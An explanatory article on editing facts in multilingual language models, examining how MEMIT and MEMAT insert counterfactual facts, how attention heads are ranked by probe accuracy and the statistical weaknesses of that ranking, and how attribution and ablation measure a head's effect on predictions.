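# Editing facts in multilingual language models by ranking and correcting attention heads

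## How facts are edited in a multilingual model

Knowledge editing techniques change particular facts in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or become outdated. Retraining a large model to fix them is expensive, so these techniques change only a small part of the network. The goal is to change the model's answer to one question without changing its answers to any others.

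Researchers built and tested most editors for English. In a model that also works in Catalan or Chinese, a correction that works in one language may fail when a user asks the same thing in another. Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy called MEMAT in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*. It extends MEMIT, an existing editor that changes the network's feed-forward layers, by adding small learned corrections to a few attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

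### One fact in English and Catalan

Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built a dataset of such triples called CounterFact, which pairs each true object with a false one. A trimmed copy, *counterfact tracing*, holds 21,919 records. In one record, the subject is Toko Yasuda, the prompt is "Toko Yasuda, the", the true continuation is "guitar" and the false one is "piano". The edit replaces the old object, guitar, with the new object, piano. The new object is deliberately false because the training data is unlikely to have contained the false fact, so a shift towards "piano" can be attributed to the edit.

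Tamayo and colleagues had to split this record in two for their Catalan version of the dataset, because Catalan needs "Toko Yasuda, el" before *piano* and "Toko Yasuda, la" before *guitarra*, and the article alone favours one answer over the other. Suppose someone inserts the new fact in English. English is then the insertion language, and the edit has worked there if the model continues the English prompt with "piano". Catalan is the test language, and the model may or may not prefer *piano* in it. When the edit also appears in the test language, researchers call this cross-lingual propagation.

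Edits made in English carry over partially to Catalan. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts in English, the new object was the model's top choice for 78.8% of the English prompts and 57.7% of the Catalan ones. *Editing Across Languages*, a survey by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), marks cross-lingual propagation as absent for MEMIT, which seems too harsh for two languages that share an alphabet and most proper names.

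Edits seem to transfer very little between Chinese and English. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 counterfactual records about Chinese history, literature and other subjects, then produced English counterparts. They inserted 1,000 of the facts into Llama3-8B with MEMIT. Edits in Chinese gave 63.21% accuracy in Chinese and 19.55% in English; edits in English gave 75.47% in English and 44.42% in Chinese. The 44.42% probably does not show partial transfer. Another editor in the same experiment, PMET, scored 19.5% to 20% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese whichever language it edited in. Those are probably close to the scores of a model in which no edit has worked, since the measure gives credit for single tokens of an answer. If so, almost nothing transferred in either direction. The number of edits does not explain this, since only ten Chinese edits gave 73.00% in Chinese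 and 21.00% in English.

The obvious remedy is to insert each fact in every language. This can work with two languages. When Hu and colleagues inserted every fact in both Chinese and English, Llama3-8B scored 63.21% in Chinese and 72.73% in English, about as well as when each language was edited alone. With more languages, the edits interfere with one another. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts in twelve languages at once. When they computed a separate MEMIT weight change for each language and added the twelve together, accuracy on Llama3.1-8B fell to zero in all twelve. Better merging methods recovered much of the loss, but none matched editing in one language. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space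 Constraints*, report that later edits also damage earlier ones when the languages are edited one after another.

Papers define "cross-lingual" and "multilingual" editing differently. Lee and colleagues reserve "cross-lingual" for tests in a language the editor never saw, and "multilingual" for editing and testing in several languages together. Durrani and colleagues use "multilingual knowledge editing" for the spread of an edit from one language to others. MEMAT fits neither definition neatly, because it inserts facts in one language and may then use a second for its corrections, so that the second language is no longer unseen.

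### The parts of the network

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length *d*. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it:

x⁽ˡ⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream at one position after layer *l*, a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of that layer's attention, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the token's starting vector and every layer's attention and MLP outputs.

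The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix, W_in, and applies a simple nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result, called the key, by a second matrix, W_out.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another, and in these models it moves information only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer divides the work among *H* attention heads. A head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions:

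head⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ = A⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ (X⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W_V)

The matrix X⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ holds the residual streams of all positions, W_V turns them into shorter vectors, and A⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ contains the weights of head *h*. The result is a short vector of *d/H* numbers per position. Each head has its own output matrix W_O, which expands this vector to the full length *d*, and the layer sums the expanded vectors of all its heads to give a⁽ˡ⁾. MEMAT reads and corrects each head's short vector, whose coordinates are specific to that head, rather than the expanded one, which enters the residual stream.

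Tamayo and colleagues used Aguila-7B, a 6.85-billion-parameter model derived from Falcon-7B. The attention heads in each layer share one value matrix, W_V, so they differ only in which tokens they attend to and how their output matrices write to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Whether an edit succeeds depends on these probabilities, such as those of "piano" and "guitar" after "Toko Yasuda, the".

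### Locate, then edit

Most editors that alter weights follow a scheme called locate-then-edit, which finds the components that matter for a fact and changes only those. The scheme began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with CounterFact. They used a procedure called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model ran normally and they recorded all its internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, after which the model usually no longer gave the correct answer. The third run kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector carried information the answer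 depended on.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking in the middle layers, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

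ROME acts on the first half of that account. It treats W_out in one MLP layer as a lookup table that maps a key representing the subject to a value representing what the model knows about it. ROME then changes W_out so that the subject's key returns exactly the value that leads to the new object, while disturbing other keys as little as possible. ROME as published inserts one fact at a time, whereas MEMIT inserts many together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that MEMIT has the same objective but replaces the exact constraint with a least-squares one, which can be solved directly for a whole batch of facts.

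### How MEMIT inserts a fact

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and chose to edit layers 3 to 8 instead of ROME's single layer. Later work generally reuses such a range for a given model architecture instead of searching again for each new fact.

To change Toko Yasuda's instrument, MEMIT computes a key at the last token of her name, the first position where the model has processed the whole name. It runs the model on the name with various random words in front and, in each chosen layer, averages the vectors that enter W_out at that token.

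To find a suitable value, the method then freezes the weights and uses gradient descent to search for a vector δ. Adding δ to the residual stream at the same token in the last chosen layer should make the model as likely as possible to continue the English prompt with "piano". The method again puts random prefixes before the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. The sum of δ and the original residual stream is the target that the edited MLPs should produce together.

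MEMIT moves toward the target one layer at a time, starting with the lowest layer it edits. In GPT-J, layer 3 covers a sixth of the distance to the target, layer 4 covers a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. MEMIT must recompute the keys and the remaining distance at each layer because changing a layer alters the input to the layers above it.

Within a layer, the new matrix W₁ is the one that minimises

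Σ_old ‖W kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖W kᵢ − mᵢ‖²

over all possible matrices W. Each kᵢ is a key and each mᵢ the value it should return. The first sum runs over the associations that the layer already holds and the second over the ones to insert, so a matrix that learns the new facts by garbling the old ones scores badly. The solution is W₁ = W₀ + Δ, with

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
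| W₀ | the layer's W_out before the edit |
| Δ | the change that MEMIT adds to it |
| K₁ | the keys of the new facts, one per column |
| M₁ | the values that those keys should return, one per column |
| R | M₁ − W₀K₁, the error of the old weights on the new facts |
| C₀ | λ times the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text |
| λ | the weight on old associations, typically 15,000 |

The superscript T turns columns into rows, and the exponent −1 denotes a matrix inverse. No list exists of the keys a model learned in training, so the method uses C₀ instead, which measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. The inverse makes the change small along heavily used directions, where a larger change would disturb many old associations.

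The formula also has something to say about languages. For a single new fact with key *k* and error *r*, a little algebra gives the change in what the layer returns for any other key k′:

Δk′ = r (kᵀC₀⁻¹k′) / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

An edit made in English affects a Catalan prompt only to the extent that the two prompts' keys overlap. The overlap may be slight if the subject has a different name in Catalan or the tokenizer splits it differently. Tamayo and colleagues found that MEMIT's edits carried over less well for such subjects.

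Toko Yasuda's name, by contrast, is the same in both languages and stands at the start of both prompts. Information flows only forwards, so the model's computation at the name cannot depend on whether English or Catalan follows. The key is therefore identical, and the edited layers return the same vector. If the model still answers correctly in English and wrongly in Catalan, the fault must lie in how it processes the rest of the sentence and how the last position uses what the edit has placed at the name. The experiments suggest that this happens, since even among subjects with identical tokens, the new object beat the old one by a smaller margin in the second language.

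### Why attention came in

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had studied that later stage in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. They divide recall into three steps. First, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position extract the one attribute that completes the prompt.

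Several interventions support this. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut the share of subject-related words that could be read from the enriched vector by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For the extraction step, Geva and colleagues translated each layer's attention output at the last position into vocabulary scores. The top word matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Attention also raised the rank of the right attribute, from around thousandth on average in the enriched subject vector to first in the attention output.

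These findings come from English prompts and two GPT models, and may not hold for other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT models but finds that Qwen models hold facts more in attention than in MLPs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that an editor can change a fact by altering weights outside the places where tracing locates it. A head's role in recall is therefore a reason to try correcting it, but does not guarantee that the correction will work.

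More recent evidence links attention directly to language. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) studied multi-step reasoning questions in five languages by transplanting the outputs of single components from a run in one language into a run in another. Transplanting MLP outputs had nearly the same effect for all twenty ordered pairs of languages, while the effect of transplanting attention outputs varied with the pair. If this also holds for simple facts, an editor that changes only MLPs leaves unchanged the part of the network where languages differ most.

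Tamayo and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues' work as a reason to look at attention. They also drew on Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method by Kenneth Li and colleagues that adds vectors to selected heads to make a model's answers more truthful. MEMAT combines that idea with MEMIT in three steps. First, MEMIT inserts the facts in the insertion language, L1. Second, MEMAT ranks the heads using the same facts in a ranking language, L2, which may be the same as L1. For each head, a small classifier called a probe predicts from the head's output whether a statement contains the old object or the new one, and MEMAT selects the heads whose probes perform best. Third, MEMAT learns a correction vector for each selected head, again in L2, and adds it to the head's output before the output matrix is applied.

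Durrani and colleagues write in their survey that MEMAT's second step ranks heads by their "contribution to predictions in target languages", but in the MEMAT paper, the method ranks them by the accuracy of the probes. A probe shows that a head's output contains information about the edited fact, which the rest of the network may or may not use. Contribution is how much that output changes the model's prediction, which MEMAT's ranking does not measure.

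## Ranking heads by what a probe can read

MEMAT's ranking of attention heads comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method for making a model's answers more truthful. The researchers studied LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often gives false answers even though its internal vectors distinguish many true answers from false ones. They wanted to find the heads that carry this distinction.

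They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran the model on every pair and recorded each head's output at the answer's last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

If z is the head's output at the last token, the probe computes

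p = σ(⟨θ, z⟩), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in z. The angle brackets mean that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability p. If p is above 0.5, the probe classifies the answer as true.

Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the probe on the best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues treat 50% as chance, though a probe that always answered "false" would reach about 56%, because the benchmark lists an average of 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy on the held-out pairs and intervened on the top K, settling on K = 48.

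### The ranking in MEMAT

Tamayo and colleagues apply this procedure to edited facts. It has six steps:

1. Insert the facts with MEMIT in the insertion language, L1.
2. Question the edited model in the ranking language, L2, and keep only the facts for which it now predicts the new object.
3. Write two sentences in L2 for each remaining fact, one ending in the old object (label 0) and one in the new object (label 1).
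4. Run the edited model on every sentence and record each head's output at the last token.
5. Train one probe per head on some of the facts.
6. Test the probes on the remaining facts, rank the heads by accuracy and keep the top K, usually 16.

Suppose L1 is Catalan and L2 is English. MEMIT makes the model continue "Toko Yasuda, el" with "piano". If the edited model also continues the English prompt with "piano", the fact stays in the set and supplies two sentences: "Toko Yasuda, the guitar", labeled 0, and "Toko Yasuda, the piano", labeled 1.

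For sentence *i* and head *h* of layer *l*, the probe's answer is

ŷᵢ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ = 1 if ⟨θ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾, zᵢ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾⟩ > 0, and 0 otherwise

This is the same rule as before, since p exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum is positive. The head's score is the share of the N held-out sentences for which the answer matches the label yᵢ:

accuracy⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ = (number of sentences with ŷᵢ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ = yᵢ) / N

The formula in the MEMAT paper differs slightly because it joins the probe's answer and the label with a logical "and", which counts only the sentences where both are 1. Taken literally, it would give the top score to a probe that labelled every sentence "new". The paper's figures show ordinary accuracy, so this is probably a notation error.

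The second step includes a filter because MEMIT fails to insert some facts. When an edit fails, label 1 goes to a word that the model still treats as wrong, so the probe trains on a wrong label. Filtering raised some of the top accuracies by about 8 points, but it can also remove a lot of data. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts in Catalan, the new object was the model's top choice for 82.6% of the Catalan prompts but only 45.2% of the English ones. If "predicts" in the second step means "ranks first", the filter removes more than half of the facts when Catalan is the insertion language and English is the ranking language.

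The best head scored close to 80% in all four pairings of English and Catalan. Tamayo and colleagues conclude that heads carry information about the truth of factual statements, largely independently of language. They add in a footnote that they use "truth" loosely, because the edit has made a false statement the correct answer.

### How much luck could contribute

Aguila-7B has 32 layers of 71 heads each, so the method trains 2,272 probes. With so many, some will score well by luck even if no head holds relevant information.

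To see how well, suppose that all 1,000 facts pass the filter. They give 2,000 sentences, and holding out a fifth of them, as Li and colleagues did, leaves 400 for testing. A probe that guesses gets 200 of these right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 sentences, or 2.5 percentage points. The largest of 2,272 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.47 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest guessing probe should therefore score about

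50 + 3.47 × 2.5 ≈ 58.7%

A score of 80% means 320 correct answers, which is 12 standard deviations above the mean and cannot be luck, even in 2,272 attempts. The assumption of independence matters little. The highest score expected by chance is lower if probes make the same mistakes. It could be higher if the two sentences about one fact tend to be right or wrong together, but it would rise only to about 62% even if they always were.

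The real test sets were probably smaller. Tamayo and colleagues do not state what fraction of the facts they held out, so the middle columns below are estimates. These estimates are based on the assumptions that a fifth of the sentences were for testing and that the filter kept the facts whose new object ranked first. The last column gives the peaks that Tamayo and colleagues report.

| L1 | L2 | Facts left of 1,000 | Test sentences | Best score by luck | Reported peak |
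|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Catalan | 826 | 330 | 60% | 78.1% |
| Catalan | English | 452 | 181 | 63% | 82.2% |
| English | English | 788 | 315 | 60% | 79.1% |
| English | Catalan | 577 | 231 | 61% | 78.6% |

All four peaks are far above what chance would produce, but the differences between them mean little. The highest peak comes from the pairing with the fewest test sentences, where random error is largest, and it exceeds the lowest by about as much as the error in comparing the two.

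Random error matters much more for the order of the heads near the top. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points when tested on 400 sentences. If a second probe has a true accuracy of 79% and the two make independent errors, the second scores higher about 36% of the time.

The peak accuracy is also probably too high, because the method picks the best head and reports its score on the same sentences. If the probes for 50 heads all had a true accuracy of 76%, the best would score about 81% on 400 sentences. The top 16 would be a random choice from the 50, and only about five of them would also rank in the top 16 on a second, independent test set. Whether MEMAT's ranking is this unstable depends on how close the heads' true accuracies are. Tamayo and colleagues don't report repeated splits, which would show how stable the ranking is.

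Checking whether a ranking of heads holds on new examples takes little compute. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranks the 144 heads of a smaller model by the effect of disabling them, first on one set of examples and then on a second. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. That figure does not carry over to rankings by probe accuracy, but the same comparison would work for them.

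Researchers can also measure the effect of luck directly instead of calculating it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses control probes trained on shuffled labels, a technique from earlier work by Hewitt and Liang. On a task where guessing gives 50%, the controls averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. For MEMAT, researchers could shuffle the labels, retrain all 2,272 probes, record the best score, and repeat the process many times. This would show how high the best score can get by chance with the real heads, accounting for any overlap in their errors.

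### What else the probes could be detecting

The probes clearly detect something that separates old objects from new ones. It may not be truth.

The model predicts "guitar" or "piano" at the word "the", but MEMAT records the heads at the next token, after the object has appeared. Recording at "the" would not separate the two English sentences, because they are identical up to that word and every head gives the same output for both. The later recording is a problem because the corrections that MEMAT goes on to train have to change the prediction, and a head that responds to a wrong answer already in the text may play no part in producing the right one.

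With different labels, a probe could work at the earlier position. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) recorded heads at the last token of a prompt containing a maths problem, before the model had written anything, and labelled each problem by whether the model went on to solve it. For edited facts, the equivalent label would be whether the edit had worked, so this design would need the failed edits that MEMAT's filter removes.

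The filter also makes it impossible to separate truth from expectation. It keeps only facts for which the model predicts the new object, so if the new object ranks first, every sentence with label 1 ends in the word the model expected most, and every sentence with label 0 ends in a word it expected less. A probe on a head that only responds to surprising words would then be very accurate. The 8-point gain from filtering fits this explanation as well as the one about truth, because the filter removes the cases where the new object was a surprise.

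TruthfulQA separates the two much better. Its questions tend to elicit popular errors, and LLaMA-7B's answers were true only about a third of the time, so the likely answer was often false. Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 points between the accuracy of the probes and the accuracy of the model's answers, and they designed their intervention to close it. In MEMAT's filtered set, the model already gives the desired answer to every prompt, so there is no such gap.

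The probes may also be detecting what the model knew before the edit. The original model had learned that Toko Yasuda plays the guitar, and traces of this may survive in some heads. A probe could use these traces to tell the two sentences apart, because training would assign "guitar" to label 0. Heads below the lowest layer that MEMIT edits have the same outputs before and after the edit, so a probe cannot be detecting the inserted fact there. Running the same probes on the unedited model would show how much of the 80% was there before the edit, but Tamayo and colleagues don't report doing this.

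Finally, the probes could be learning which label usually goes with each word. Many facts in CounterFact share the same objects, such as the guitar or the piano for musicians. If "guitar" is the old object in 70% of the sentences that contain it, a probe can get 70% of those sentences right by recognising the word and ignoring subjects such as Toko Yasuda. A classifier trained on the object alone would measure this effect, but a control with shuffled labels would not, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

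Testing the probes on other sentences could distinguish some of these explanations. One could train the probes as MEMAT does, then apply them to true statements about musicians whose facts nobody has edited, such as "John Lennon plays the guitar". A probe that detects inserted facts should label such a sentence 0 or give an unclear result, while one that detects truth or expectation should label it 1. Separating truth from expectation would require true statements to which the model assigns low probability, or false ones to which it assigns high probability, as in TruthfulQA.

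### Are the heads independent of language?

On a poster about their work, Tamayo and colleagues write that heads encode the truthfulness of facts "in a language-independent manner". Their evidence is that the best accuracy is close to 80% for every choice of L1 and L2.

This shows that some heads in Aguila-7B give accurate probes for English sentences and some do for Catalan ones, but they may not be the same heads. Each pairing has its own probes and weights, so a model with entirely separate heads for the two languages could produce the same four peaks. Comparing the top 16 heads for English with the top 16 for Catalan would test this directly. If the two rankings were unrelated, the lists would share 0.11 heads on average (16 × 16 / 2,272), so even three or four shared heads would be strong evidence of more overlap than chance would produce. The comparison should keep L1 fixed so that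 both rankings come from the same edited model.

A stricter test would be to train a probe on a head's outputs for English sentences and apply it, without retraining, to the same head's outputs for Catalan sentences. If the probe still worked, the head would be representing the distinction in a similar way in both languages. The test should use facts whose object is a different word in each language, such as "guitar" and *guitarra*. Otherwise the probe might succeed only by detecting the word itself, as it could with "piano", which is the same in both languages.

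The filter also biases the result towards the conclusion. When L1 and L2 differ, it keeps only the facts that have already carried over from one language to the other, which are probably fewer than half when L1 is Catalan and L2 is English. The 82.2% therefore leaves out the facts that a cross-lingual correction most needs to reach, those where MEMIT's edit did not carry over to English.

The edit produces the same vector at Toko Yasuda's name in both languages, so the same heads may well use it in both, but we cannot tell from the four peaks whether they do.

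### Do heads with good probes make good targets?

Even if the ranking were stable and the probe detected truth, the chosen heads might not affect the model's answers. The probe is trained on the head's short vector alone, without the output matrix or the later layers, so its weights θ can pick out a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Information about correctness also tends to appear in many heads at once. When Li and colleagues trained a single probe on the outputs of all heads together, it reached 84.4%, only 1.1 points more than the best head alone, so the other heads added almost nothing new. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses probes on 960 heads to predict the gap between whether an answer is correct and the probability the model assigned to it. The 526 highest-scoring heads are needed to reach 80% of the heads' total score. This total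 counts the same information again each time it appears in another head, so the figure may reflect repetition as much as how widely the signal is spread. Either way, it gives little reason to single out 16 heads. Later heads can pick up information that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and a probe cannot distinguish the head where it originated from one that copies it.

Probe accuracy can fail to rank heads when the task is easy. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, includes a task in which the model must use a fixed ending. Probes on 650 heads classified every validation example correctly. Inference-Time Intervention needed only 48 heads, so the software's tie-breaking determined which ones it used. Intervening on those heads succeeded 0.0% of the time. MEMAT avoids such ties because its probes' accuracy is well below 100%, but the result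 shows that a head can be useless as a target even when its probe is perfect.

More moderate probe accuracies don't guarantee that an intervention will work either. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeats Li and colleagues' procedure on several models. In a Llama model, the best head had a validation accuracy of 78.5%, almost the same as MEMAT's peaks, yet intervening on the selected heads gave no positive gain. Three other models did meet the study's criterion of a positive gain.

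Dutta and colleagues found that ranking heads by probe accuracy can seriously harm a model's performance. They could decode correctness from most heads in their models. When they applied Inference-Time Intervention to the heads with the best probes, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. Intervening on random heads gave no reliable benefit. Intervening on heads chosen by their estimated effect on the next token raised accuracy on GSM8K, an easier set of problems, by an average of 16 points across three models. The two methods also push the heads in different directions, so some of the damage may come from the direction rather than the choice of heads. However, they recorded the heads at the position where the model starts its answer, so recording at the wrong position cannot explain the failure.

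The most useful comparison for MEMAT would apply the same intervention to heads chosen by probes and heads chosen at random. Li and colleagues instead compared their 48 heads with all heads at once and with individual coordinates selected from across the network. On a combined score for truthful and informative answers, the 48 heads reached 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for all heads, 39.2% for the coordinates, and 30.5% for the model without any intervention. This is good evidence for changing a few heads instead of all of them, but changing 48 random heads might also have worked better than changing them all.

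*ChainSearch* (2026) compares randomly chosen heads with heads whose average outputs differ most between correct and incorrect reasoning, using a synthetic reasoning task. No version of the intervention improved results consistently with either choice, so the experiment cannot show which way of choosing heads is better.

These studies are evidence against choosing heads by probe accuracy, but less clear evidence against MEMAT as a whole. Most of the interventions they test add a vector calculated from the recorded outputs or from the probe. *ChainSearch* also tests vectors found by direct optimisation. These brought no consistent benefit either, but nothing else worked reliably on that task. MEMAT learns its corrections by gradient descent on the model's predictions, which may find a useful change even in a badly chosen head. In that case, MEMAT could work well even if its ranking contributed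 nothing.

Training the same corrections on 16 random heads would test whether the ranking matters. Tamayo and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 48 heads, always from the top of the ranking, and report no random set. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* makes this kind of comparison. On a copying task, disabling its five top-ranked heads had an average effect about 14 times that of random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. The selected heads also stood out against random heads from the same layers, a check against the possibility that any head in those layers would do. But when the study subtracted their effect on an arithmetic task, the remainder fell within the range for random heads. For MEMAT, far fewer than 1,000 draws would be informative. Each draw requires training a new set of corrections, which took about 25 minutes on a GPU for 16 heads, so twenty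 random sets would take a little over eight hours.

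## Measuring a head's contribution to the prediction

A probe cannot show whether a head affects the answer, so researchers measure that effect mainly with direct logit attribution, ablation, and activation patching. When ablation and patching require too much compute, researchers use a gradient approximation instead.

All of these need a number that stands for the model's prediction. For an edited fact, a good choice is the margin between the two objects:

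D = (score of the new object) − (score of the old object)

The scores are logits, the values the model computes before softmax. D is positive when the model prefers the new object. A head that raises both objects' scores equally, such as one that favours nouns in general, leaves D unchanged. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring a difference in logits like D rather than the probability of the answer, partly because probability can miss heads that make the answer less likely.

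Both objects must be able to follow the same prompt. The Catalan prompt for Toko Yasuda doesn't allow this because of its article, so the examples below use an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The English prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The Catalan prompt is "La Torre Eiffel és a la ciutat de", and either *Roma* or *París* can complete it.

### Direct logit attribution

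Because the final residual stream is a sum, the margin is also a sum, with one term per component. Let o be the vector that head *h* adds at the last token, after its output matrix. Let u_new and u_old be the output vectors of the two objects, whose products with the residual stream give their scores. The head's direct contribution is

direct(h) = ⟨u_new − u_old, o⟩ / s

The model divides the final residual stream by s to standardise its length, a step called layer normalisation. One run of the model gives the direct contributions of all its heads.

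*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's contribution by the earlier token it comes from. In the Eiffel Tower example, this would show how much of a head's contribution comes from the tower's name, where MEMIT places the edit, and how much comes from the rest of the prompt.

Direct attribution can mislead when later layers change what a head has written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an extreme case in a four-layer model, where six of the eight third-layer heads together removed about 91% of what one first-layer head had added. They then wrote four prompts for which direct attribution indicated that the first-layer head favoured the right word, such as "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its attribution score stayed the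 same, so the head could not have been using the prompt.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projections of this kind with direct effects measured by intervention and finds that they differ only in magnitude. However, a direct effect leaves out the later layers by definition, so this agreement does not rule out the problem that Janiak and colleagues found.

### Ablation

Ablation switches a head off and measures the damage:

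ablation(h) = L(head off) − L(normal run)

L is a loss, so it is lower when the model does better. With L = −D, the result is the drop in the margin. It includes both the head's direct contribution and everything later layers do with its output.

The method requires one run for each head on each prompt, so testing Aguila-7B's 2,272 heads on 1,000 facts would take about 2.3 million runs. With prompts of only ten tokens, these runs would take about an hour on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. A sample of 100 facts would take about five minutes.

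The simplest way to switch off a head is to set its output to zero. But a head may add nearly the same vector to every Catalan sentence, and zeroing removes this vector along with anything specific to the Eiffel Tower. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt chosen at random. For an edited fact, an average over Catalan prompts about other subjects would preserve what the head does for Catalan in general and remove only what it does for that fact.

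Zeroing a head can also give misleading results because of layer normalisation. If the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream, removing it shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller divisor s and every other contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The divisor fell for all of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. Using the margin between two objects' scores reduces this problem. If the objects score 15 and 13.5 and the divisor falls by 2%, the higher score rises by about 0.3 but the margin by only 0.03.

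### Three heads, ranked three ways

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the edit worked in English, where the margin for "Rome" over "Paris" is +1.5, but not in Catalan, where the margin for *Roma* over *París* is −0.4. The table gives results for three heads. The probe accuracies would come from many facts, and the other figures from this fact alone.

| Head | Layer | Language | Probe accuracy | Direct attribution | Drop in margin under ablation |
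|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | English | 71% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| A | 12 | Catalan | 70% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 26 | English | 66% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 26 | Catalan | 65% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 29 | English | 80% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 29 | Catalan | 79% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In English, probe accuracy ranks the heads C, A, B. Direct attribution ranks them B, A, C, and ablation ranks them A, B, C.

Head C has the best probe but no effect on the prediction. This may be because the later layers don't use the information the probe detects, or because the head responds only once the object has appeared, one token after the point where the other two measures apply.

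Head A contributes little directly, but the prediction depends on it. It might copy information about the tower to the last token, where later heads and MLPs turn it into a higher score for "Rome". Switching A off removes its own 0.1 and another 1.1 that passes through these later layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to separate direct and indirect effects. This technique changes a head's output along only one route, such as the direct route to the final scores. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) notes that indirect effects can in theory cancel the direct effect or even reverse the total.

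Head B has the largest direct contribution, 0.9, but switching it off causes a drop of only 0.3 because later components make up the other 0.6. Researchers call this self-repair, and call heads that compensate in this way backup heads.

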